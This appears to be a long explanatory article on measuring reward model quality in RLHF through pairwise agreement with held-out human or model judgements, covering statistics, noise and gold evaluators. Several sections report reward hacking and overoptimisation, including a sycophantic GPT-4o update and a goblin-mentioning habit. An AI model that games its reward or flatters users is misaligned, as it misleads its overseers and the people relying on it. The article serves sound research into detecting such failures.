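# Pairwise agreement with held-out human preferences as a measure of reward model quality in RLHF experiments

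## What is a proxy reward, and why measure its quality?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. It suits tasks such as summarising an article or answering an open question, where nobody can write a formula for a good response but most people can say which of two is better. Training involves far more responses than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that score highly.

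That score is a proxy reward because training optimises it in place of the human judgement that developers care about. Every reward model scores some responses wrongly, and a policy trained hard against it may learn to produce those responses in particular. Anyone running an RLHF experiment therefore needs some idea of how good the proxy is. The usual measure is pairwise agreement, which compares how the proxy ranks pairs of responses with how a separate, trusted judge ranks them.

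### From demonstrations to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that later work treats as standard. The team built on earlier summarisation research and used the procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

The work began with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model continues text, which is different from following an instruction, so about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting policy, and a frozen copy usually serves as a reference point later.

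Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts at this stage yielded many more comparisons. However, pairs from the same ranking are closely related. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to process each prompt's pairs as one unit.

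To build the reward model, the researchers took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which produces words, and trained the rest to output a single number. They used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, both to save computation and because training at the larger size could be unstable.

The last stage is policy optimisation. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm on 31,000 prompts without human labels. No person checks the scores at this stage, so any mistake in the reward model carries over into the policy's training.

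Training on an imperfect proxy can still improve a model substantially. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

Developers can also repeat the process, collecting comparisons of the improved policy's responses and training a new reward model on them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as normal practice in production systems. Many experiments run the stages only once, so as the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like those it was trained on.

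### How comparisons become scores

A labeller's verdict is a choice, while the policy needs a number to raise. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the model gives the probability that a person prefers a:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

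The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference z between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If response a scores 1.5 and response b scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers a is about 73%.

Training compares such predictions with what the labellers chose. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences, which for one pair is:

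loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

In the example, if the labeller chose a, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the labeller chose b, the loss is −log(0.27), or about 1.31, and training makes a larger adjustment towards reversing the order of the two scores. Training on many thousands of pairs produces a model that can score responses no labeller has seen.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a reward of 1.5 has no meaning by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Such a shift does not change which of two responses a model scores higher, which is one reason experimenters compare a proxy's choices with its judge's.

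### Applying and limiting optimisation pressure

How much a flawed proxy matters depends on how hard the experimenter optimises against it. RLHF usually includes a brake, the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting policy, and training subtracts a multiple of it from the reward:

objective = average of [proxy reward − β × KL divergence]

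In practice, the training code takes the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to produce a response, multiplies it by β, and subtracts the result from the response's score. Suppose a response scores 2.0 and the policy is now 20 times as likely to produce it as the starting policy was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the response counts as 1.7 with β at 0.1 and 0.5 with β at 0.5. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model's training data came from, and a small β lets it move further away to increase its reward.

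Best-of-n applies optimisation pressure without training the policy. The experimenter samples n responses to a prompt, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n raises the pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the KL divergence of the selected responses from ordinary ones as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly, reaching only about 10 in their largest experiment, where n was 60,000. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for the same gain in reward, so a given KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

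### What happens when the pressure is too high

To check whether rising proxy reward reflects real improvement, experimenters need a separate evaluator whose judgments they treat as the truth. This gold evaluator can be people, another reward model, or a language model acting as judge. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much.

They found that the proxy reward and the gold score rise together at first, but then the gold score levels off and begins to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Many experiments have since reproduced this pattern. The later stage is called overoptimisation, and it is caused by reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in its reward.

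*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a proxy that can look sound and still go wrong in this way. A model has three possible responses to a prompt, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The proxy mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature, and the third response has so much of that feature that it gets the highest score. The proxy ranks the two common responses correctly.

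The paper follows the example through RLHF, but the arithmetic is simpler for best-of-n. With a single sample, average true quality is 0.74. With n = 4 it rises to 0.84, because selecting by proxy score mostly replaces response 2 with response 1. The proxy has the same flaw at every n, but the rare bad response is seldom in a small set of samples and almost always in a large enough one. Best-of-n selects it whenever it appears, so average quality falls to 0.73 by n = 20, slightly below where it started, and to 0.47 by n = 100.

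Real training runs show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, or lists of marking criteria, instead of a learned reward model. On a medical benchmark that differed from the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

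Training too much against a flawed proxy does not always lower real quality eventually. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample: a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong value but ranks them all perfectly, so best-of-n under it does no harm at any n. The same paper describes other possible courses, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in holding that too much training against any flawed scoring system will eventually lower real quality. It is more convincing when it reports that overoptimisation recurs across RLHF, best-of-n and methods that train directly on preferences without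 a separate reward model.

The KL penalty does not solve the problem either. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) saw the gold reward collapse under a standard training method with β at 0.01, and even under their proposed remedy with β at 0.001. On this evidence, some penalty is worth having, but it only limits how far the policy moves and does not correct errors in the reward.

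Errors in a proxy reward can have odd effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Developers had designed one reward signal to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, it unintentionally tended to score responses containing those words higher than other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of their mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to responses without that personality.

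### Measuring the proxy by its choices

Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs on which the proxy and the gold evaluator prefer the same response. Many papers call it accuracy. Here is the calculation for five invented pairs:

| Pair | Proxy score for A | Proxy score for B | Proxy prefers | Gold evaluator prefers | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | B | B | Yes |
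| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | A | B | No |
| 4 | −0.4 | −1.0 | A | A | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | B | B | Yes |

The two agree on four pairs out of five, so pairwise agreement is 80%. A proxy that chose at random would average 50%.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models matched the choices of the held-out labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups.

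Such a percentage is hard to interpret. People disagree with one another about many pairs, so even an excellent proxy will fall short of 100%, and the figure also depends on which pairs the experimenter picks. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that selecting responses by the proxy will improve quality. In the three-response example, the proxy agrees with the truth on about 92% of pairs drawn from the model's ordinary output, excluding pairs of identical responses, yet best-of-100 selection with the same proxy lowers average quality to 0.47.

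A sound check of a reward model uses held-out judgements, meaning ones that nobody has used to train the reward model or the policy, or to choose settings or checkpoints. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can happen when the check resembles the reward. An update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users, partly by their thumbs ratings, and both this test and most offline evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

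Finally, agreement helps experimenters interpret tests of a mitigation, meaning a change to the reward model or to training that should reduce reward hacking. The measured benefit of a mitigation may depend on the proxy in the experiment. The mitigation that Ono and colleagues tested had its largest advantage over standard training when the reward model had learned from few preference pairs, and this advantage shrank as the data grew. A team that tested it only on a weak proxy would have judged it more effective than a team that tested it only on a good one.

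## How is pairwise agreement measured, and what does a percentage mean?

Pairwise agreement estimates, from a sample, how often the proxy and the gold evaluator would prefer the same response across all pairs of a given kind, such as pairs of responses from the starting policy to users' prompts. An experimenter can check only a few hundred or a few thousand of those pairs, and the result depends on which pairs they choose, who judges them and how they count ambiguous cases.

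### From pairs to a percentage

The experimenter first draws prompts at random from the population that the result should describe, leaving out any that played a part in training. The policy writes two responses to each prompt. The gold evaluator picks the better one without seeing the proxy's scores, and the proxy then scores both. If v is +1 when the evaluator prefers response a and −1 when the evaluator prefers response b, pairwise agreement over n pairs is:

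A = (number of pairs where r(a) − r(b) has the same sign as v) / n

Only the sign of the difference counts, so a proxy that puts the better response ahead by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that puts it ahead by 10. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves A unchanged. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this property order consistency and argue that a reward model needs nothing more, because picking good responses only requires ranking them correctly. The argument fits best-of-n well but fits reinforcement learning with a KL penalty less well, because there the size of a reward difference affects how far the policy moves.

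### Ties, response order and chance

People sometimes judge two responses equally good. Researchers usually drop these pairs, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early RLHF project on summarising Reddit posts. Annotators called 4.9% of comparisons a tie in *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following. The share was 18% (148 of 821 usable verdicts) in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where 87 people compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal details. Ties are mostly close calls, so dropping them leaves an easier set of pairs.

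Keeping ties as a third option also lowers agreement, because one annotator may see a difference where another sees none. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs and could answer "same". The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite answers on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred a response and the other answered "same".

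The proxy can produce ties too. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but a language model that marks each response out of 100 often does. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared such marks with travel experts' choices between holiday itineraries. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts on 62.0% of the pairs to which it gave different marks, but on only 43.2% of all pairs when ties counted as errors. Counting each tie as half correct, the average result of breaking ties by coin toss, gives about 58%. All three figures come from the same marks, so a reported percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

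Response order matters when the evaluator reads both responses together, because people and judge models may favour one position. Experimenters can randomise the order or collect a verdict in each order and combine them, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did with its judge models. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, showed a judge model every pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where it chose the same response both times. This reduces position bias but also removes many close pairs, so agreement will be higher on the remaining pairs than on the full set.

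The 50% that a proxy would get by guessing applies only to two-way choices. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for the best of four responses, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Cohen's kappa puts such results on a common scale by measuring how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement a judge has covered:

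kappa = (A − chance) / (1 − chance)

For two-way choices with chance at 50%, kappa is 2A − 1. The 60% on four-way choices gives a kappa of 0.47, almost the same as the 0.46 for 73% on two-way choices. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, which also uses groups of four, need the same adjustment before anyone compares their scores with pairwise results.

Chance agreement is 50% only if the choices are balanced. Suppose an experimenter always shows the new model's response first, and both the evaluator and the proxy pick it 80% of the time. They would agree on 68% of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated, and an observed agreement of 75% would give a kappa of just 0.22. Randomising the order brings chance agreement back to 50%, but a crude rule may still exceed that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%, close to the score from always choosing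 the type of response (with or without memory) that users preferred more often. It is therefore worth reporting the score of a simple rule, such as "choose the longer response", on the same pairs.

### How precise is the estimate?

Each pair contributes a 1 for agreement or a 0 for disagreement, so the ordinary formula for a proportion applies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it with every evaluation result:

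standard error = √(A(1 − A) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. At A = 0.70, the interval is about ±2.8 percentage points with 1,000 independent pairs and ±6.4 with 200. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so an interval of ±1 point would take about 8,000 pairs.

Pairs from the same prompt are not independent. When one of Ouyang and colleagues' labellers ranked nine responses, all 36 resulting pairs came from one person's reading of one request, and each response appeared in eight of them. If the proxy misjudges one response, it may get several pairs wrong at once. When each prompt contributes m pairs whose results have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured agreement is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 1,008 pairs from 28 prompts, even a weak correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance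 by 4.5 and widens the interval from 2.8 points to about 6. The 1,008 pairs then give about as much information as 224 independent pairs.

Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that adds up the correlations in the data. On three language model benchmarks with related questions, the clustered error was between 1.1 and 3 times the simple one. Another method is to resample whole groups of related items many times and measure how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases of the same question, and cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the same were true of a reward model test, a reported standard error of 2.8 points would really be between 5 and 7. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, now does these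 calculations automatically, so there is little reason to leave them out. The simplest solution is to draw one pair per prompt, which avoids the problem.

A fixed budget can go toward more pairs or more verdicts per pair. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of test questions and a part from noise in each answer. Repeated verdicts reduce only the noise, while new pairs reduce both, so the best way to estimate A is to collect one verdict on each of as many pairs as possible. Repeated verdicts are still needed to measure how noisy the verdicts are.

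Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs than these intervals suggest, provided that both models score the same ones. Suppose that over 1,000 pairs the first model agrees with the evaluator on 720 and the second on 700. Treated as separate tests, the difference is 2 points plus or minus 4, which could easily be luck. But suppose both models are right on 670 pairs and both wrong on 250. These pairs cannot separate the models, and all the evidence comes from the other 80, where the first model wins 50 and the second wins 30. If b and c are these two counts, the standard error of the difference is:

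√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 2 points plus or minus 1.7, so the first model is probably better. Pairing helps most when the two models make similar mistakes. A judge model's verdicts can change from one run to the next, so averaging several runs reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that reducing noise in these ways lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

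For the same reason, small gaps between separately reported percentages may not reflect a real difference. Qu and colleagues report that their scoring method agreed with experts on 61.2% of pairs when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 60.1% when the same model compared the itineraries directly. With a smaller Gemini model, the 95% interval for their method runs from 53% to 67%. Without a paired interval for the difference, a gap of about one point is weak evidence that one method agrees with experts more often than the other.

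### Easy pairs and hard pairs

A narrow interval only shows that the experimenter has measured agreement precisely on one kind of pair. A proxy might agree with people on 95% of easy pairs, where one response is clearly better, and on 60% of hard ones. The same proxy would then score 77.5% on an even mix and 67% if four fifths of the pairs were hard.

The mix of easy and hard pairs can change which proxy scores higher. Suppose a second proxy scores 85% on easy pairs and 68% on hard ones. It scores 76.5% on an even mix, slightly below the first proxy, but when four fifths of the pairs are hard, it scores 71.4%, which is higher than the first proxy's score.

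Differences this large occur in practice. Stiennon and colleagues tested one 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on several sets of pairs. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries. When labellers had made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

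People find the same pairs hard. The researchers on that project agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time when one was a random sample from a weaker model and the other was written by a person. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two extreme cases from the same data. The 22 votes on one pair of summaries were split evenly, while 22 people agreed unanimously on another pair. They attribute much of this variation to the gap in quality between the two summaries.

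Experimenters often select pairs in ways that make the test easier. Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only verdicts in which the labellers were fairly confident. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* generated 100 pairs for each participant, showed the participant the 15 with the largest relevant differences, and tested its models only on the 291 pairs where people had called one response "much better". Its own reward model scored 72.8% on these. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model detects clear preferences, but the score would probably be lower on all the pairs that users might see. Reporting agreement separately for close and clear pairs would let readers calculate the figure for any mix of the two.

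### How often do people agree with each other?

Because people disagree about many pairs, a reward model's agreement rate needs to be compared with a human agreement rate, ideally on the same pairs. The table gives some published rates for two-way comparisons. It includes *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark whose student annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

| Source | Who was compared | Agreement |
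|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers, training data | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeller and researcher | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% ± 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two held-out labellers | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Quan | Two annotators, mostly Chinese conversations | 74% |
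| *RMB* | Annotators, helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Annotators, harmlessness | 86% |

Most of the rates are between 70% and 77%, but agreement varies with the type of task. In *HREF*, it ranged from about 60% to 74%. Disagreement remains even with care and expertise. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, yet the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with each other only 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed the comparisons first, they agreed on about 95%. That suggests many disagreements came from something one person had missed or weighed differently, though discussion may also lead people to give way.

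Individuals are also inconsistent. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better". With so few cases, the overall figure could be off by more than 10 points, and the difference between the 74% and 59% rates could be chance, though it fits the other evidence that judgments are least reliable on close pairs.

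### Correcting for noisy verdicts

A simple model turns these human rates into a ceiling for the proxy. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, meaning the response that most of a very large panel would choose. Each labeller gives the wrong answer with probability q, which is the same for every pair, and labellers make their errors independently. The proxy prefers the right response on a share a of pairs, which is its latent agreement. It matches a labeller's verdict when both are right or both are wrong:

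A_obs = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

Two labellers also agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement between them, H, is:

H = (1 − q)² + q²

Solving the second equation for q and then the first for a gives:

q = (1 − √(2H − 1)) / 2

a = (A_obs − q) / (1 − 2q)

With H = 0.73, q is about 0.16. A perfect proxy (a = 1) would match a labeller's verdict about 84% of the time. A proxy with 70% observed agreement has about 80% latent agreement.

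Two annotators disagree more often than each one makes an error, because either of them can cause a disagreement. By the formulas, agreement of 75% implies an error rate of only about 15%, and agreement of 60% implies about 28%. The first of two common misreadings is to treat the rate of disagreement as the rate of error. Quan, for example, takes agreement of 60% to 75% between annotators to mean that at least 25% of the labels are noise.

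The second is to treat human agreement as the ceiling. If the reward model is as accurate as one labeller, then a equals 1 − q and A_obs equals H. A reward model that matches the human rate is therefore as good as one labeller, and a better one could score higher. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model reached 66.5% on news summaries, where labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Under these assumptions, the ceiling for observed agreement was 79%. The reward model's latent agreement was about 78%, so it still had the wrong preference on about a fifth of the pairs.

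The correction also increases uncertainty. With H at 0.73, each point of error in A_obs becomes about 1.5 points of error in a, so an interval of ±2.8 points becomes ±4.1 points. H is also an estimate, and raising it from 0.69 to 0.77 lowers the latent agreement in the example from 82% to 77%.

The correction has to match how the experimenter collected the verdicts. Qu and colleagues used a version for three possible answers, since their experts could also reject both itineraries. They started from 71.7% agreement between experts and raised their method's 60.3% to a latent 68.9%. However, the 60.3% measured agreement with the majority vote of three experts, while the correction assumed the error rate of a single expert, which is higher. In the simpler two-answer model, one expert would be wrong on 17% of pairs and a majority of three on about 8%. Using the majority's error rate would give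 a latent figure of only about 62%.

The people who set the ceiling should also be different from the people whose verdicts test the proxy. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies the labelling of emotions in text, explains that a ceiling built from the same annotations as the test will fit their random quirks. The paper therefore splits each item's annotators into two groups, one to set the ceiling and one to test the classifier. If a classifier then scores above the ceiling, the paper treats this as a warning of leaked test labels or a badly estimated ceiling, not as evidence that the classifier is superhuman.

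### Are human errors really independent?

The model assumes that all pairs are equally error-prone. Combining several verdicts is one way to test this, because a majority vote should cancel many errors if they are independent. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common verdict of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. The model predicts about 78%. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which everyone was guessing at random, the figure would have stayed at 72%.

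This counts against the coin-toss explanation, but it does not show that every pair has the same error rate. The figures of 72% for one labeller and 77% for three would also arise if labellers picked the better summary about 90% of the time on half the pairs and about 74% on the other half.

Qu and colleagues offer a different check, but its success was nearly guaranteed. Their model predicts that all three experts should agree on 59.4% of pairs, and they agreed on 59.0%. When three people choose between two options, the average agreement between pairs of people determines how often all three agree, however the errors are distributed. A third option weakens this link only when all three people give different answers, which happened here on about 3% of pairs.

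The votes that Gooding and Mansoor report are stronger evidence against a constant error rate. If every labeller had a 16% chance of error on every pair, 22 votes would split evenly on about 2 in 10,000 pairs. The whole dataset contains 64,832 judgements, enough for fewer than 3,000 pairs with 22 votes each. Gooding and Mansoor picked this example to make a point, but if the error rate were constant, finding even one such split in the dataset would be surprising.

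In theory, too, annotators should err more often when two responses are close in value. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model follows if each annotator judges a response by its true value plus a personal bias with a particular distribution. The chance of a wrong verdict then depends on the gap in value between the two responses, falling from about 45% for a gap of 0.2 to about 5% for a gap of 3.

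For a given rate of agreement between labellers, uneven noise lowers the highest observed agreement a proxy can reach. When labellers agree 73% of the time, that maximum is 84% if all pairs are equally noisy, and 73% if some pairs are labelled at random and the rest unanimously. Real data presumably fall in between. When noise is uneven, the correction tends to overestimate the latent agreement of a proxy that makes more errors on the pairs people find hard. The earlier proxy has 95% latent agreement on easy pairs and 60% on hard ones, in an even mix. If labellers are wrong on 5% of the easy pairs and 35% of the hard ones, they agree with each other 72.5% of the time, and the proxy's observed agreement is about 72%. The formula then gives a latent agreement of 82%, but the true figure is 77.5%.

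Some disagreements are not errors. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in human preference data into ten categories and found that most came from factors such as unclear tasks or differing tastes in response style, which challenges the assumption that they are simple noise. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict.

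Suppose 60% of users always prefer short responses and 40% always prefer detailed ones. Two users picked at random will agree 52% of the time, and the formula would give each of them an error rate of 40%, although nobody has made a mistake. A proxy that gives each response a single score can agree with users at most 60% of the time, while one that also takes into account which kind of user is asking could reach 100%. "Latent agreement" here means agreement with the majority's taste, so improving it does not help the other 40% of users.

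Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should identify the kind of disagreement in their data before trying to average it out. Some annotators have no opinion and answer because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot, which changes with the wording or order of presentation. Others hold stable views but understand a word such as "helpful" differently. In their experiments on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were random noise around a shared opinion, removing those annotators should change few majority verdicts.

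Asking the same people twice helps to separate these explanations. People with different but stable values will agree with themselves much more often than with each other, while careless or undecided people won't reliably agree with themselves or each other. However, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who consistently misunderstands the question will also agree with themselves. It is therefore safest to report the raw agreement and the human rate first, and to present any corrected figure as the result of stated assumptions.

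### What happens when the training labels are noisy?

The same unreliable verdicts also train the reward model, but it may still be an accurate proxy. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a random share of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They concluded that accuracy was largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

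Random flips do less damage than one might expect because they weaken a preference without reversing it. If 90% of labellers would prefer response a, then flipping 30% of the labels reduces its share to 66%. Most labels would still favour response a, so a model with enough data will still rank it first. But the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the noise increased. In this example, the gap between the two responses' scores would shrink from 2.2 to about 0.7. Pairwise agreement does not measure that change, but a policy trained with the same KL penalty would have a weaker incentive to change.

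The headline result slightly overstates how well the models did, however. With 30% of labels flipped, they kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. Since guessing gives 50% accuracy, a model that peaked at 70% and kept 78.9% of that would score about 55%, losing most of its advantage over guessing. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and most other combinations of model and dataset did much better.

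Real disagreement is also unevenly spread, and the evidence favours keeping some of the difficult pairs. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each and tested them on a random set. The model trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement did clearly worst, but the model trained on a range of agreement levels did better than the one trained on the pairs with the highest agreement, and best overall. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than nothing, and that dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

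None of these results shows that reward models can handle labels that are wrong in a consistent direction. If labellers habitually favour longer responses, more data will reinforce the habit, and a reward model that has learned it will score higher on a test set from the same labellers. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this when they used the same pool of workers for training and evaluation. Success on such a test showed that the model had fitted those workers' judgements, but not that the judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

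## What stands in for human judgement, and how far can it be trusted?

RLHF aims at responses that people prefer, so people are the obvious gold evaluators. Most experiments use a model instead, because having people judge responses throughout a training run takes too much work. *Rubric Dropout* scored its medical runs every 20 steps on 1,000 prompts, or about 30,000 responses per run over 600 steps. At three minutes per response, people would need 1,500 hours to judge a single run.

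### The synthetic gold model

Gao and colleagues introduced the design that most later experiments copy. They wanted to fit curves showing how true quality changes with optimisation, which requires many measurements of small differences. Their gold evaluator was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons.

A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and in each pair the researchers always labelled the response the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held out 10,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. They calculated the proxies' loss on the held-out pairs, which could also be used to measure agreement.

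When a gold model supplies the labels, they contain no noise, so a proxy's agreement with them could in principle reach 100%. Human labels are noisy, which lowers the maximum agreement a proxy can reach. A proxy that agrees with a gold model 80% of the time may therefore be no more accurate than one that agrees with human labellers 70% of the time.

### Which models do experimenters use now?

Some later experiments keep the whole design, so the gold evaluator also labels the proxy's training data. Ono and colleagues do this, as do *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). In other experiments, the training reward comes from a separate source and the gold evaluator only scores the policy's responses. Examples are *Rubric Dropout*, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao,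 Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which uses a panel of three judges.

| Experiment | Gold evaluator | Proxy | Does the gold evaluator label the proxy's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | Reward models, 3M to 3B | Yes |
| Ono and colleagues | Skywork-Reward 8B or GPT-4.1 Nano | Reward models, 1B to 3B | Yes |
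| Aouad and colleagues | Nemotron 70B reward model | Reward models, 0.6B to 4B | Yes |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Large judge model trained on Reddit votes for stories | Smaller judge models | Yes |
| *Rubric Dropout* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B | Mostly hand-written scoring rules | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B with a rubric | No |

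Experimenters usually want the gold evaluator to be more capable than the proxy. Ono and colleagues therefore switched from Skywork-Reward to GPT-4.1 Nano for their larger models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies its 7-billion-parameter gold model by noting that it is far larger than the proxies.

Size is an unreliable guide, however. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model Ono and colleagues used scored 93.1% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but only 62.2% on PPE's test of human preferences, where guessing would give about 50%. A newer model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 65.3% on the same PPE test, and a newer one with 8 billion scored 77.3%. Disagreement among the human voters lowers all three PPE scores, but it cannot explain the 15-point gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models.

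### What does an experiment gain and lose?

A gold model is consistent and cheap enough to score every checkpoint, and another team can repeat the experiment using the same model as ground truth. Experimenters can also control aspects of the labels that they can't control with human annotators. For example, Aouad and colleagues collected 300,000 comparisons from one gold model, then repeated their experiments with a known amount of random noise in the labels.

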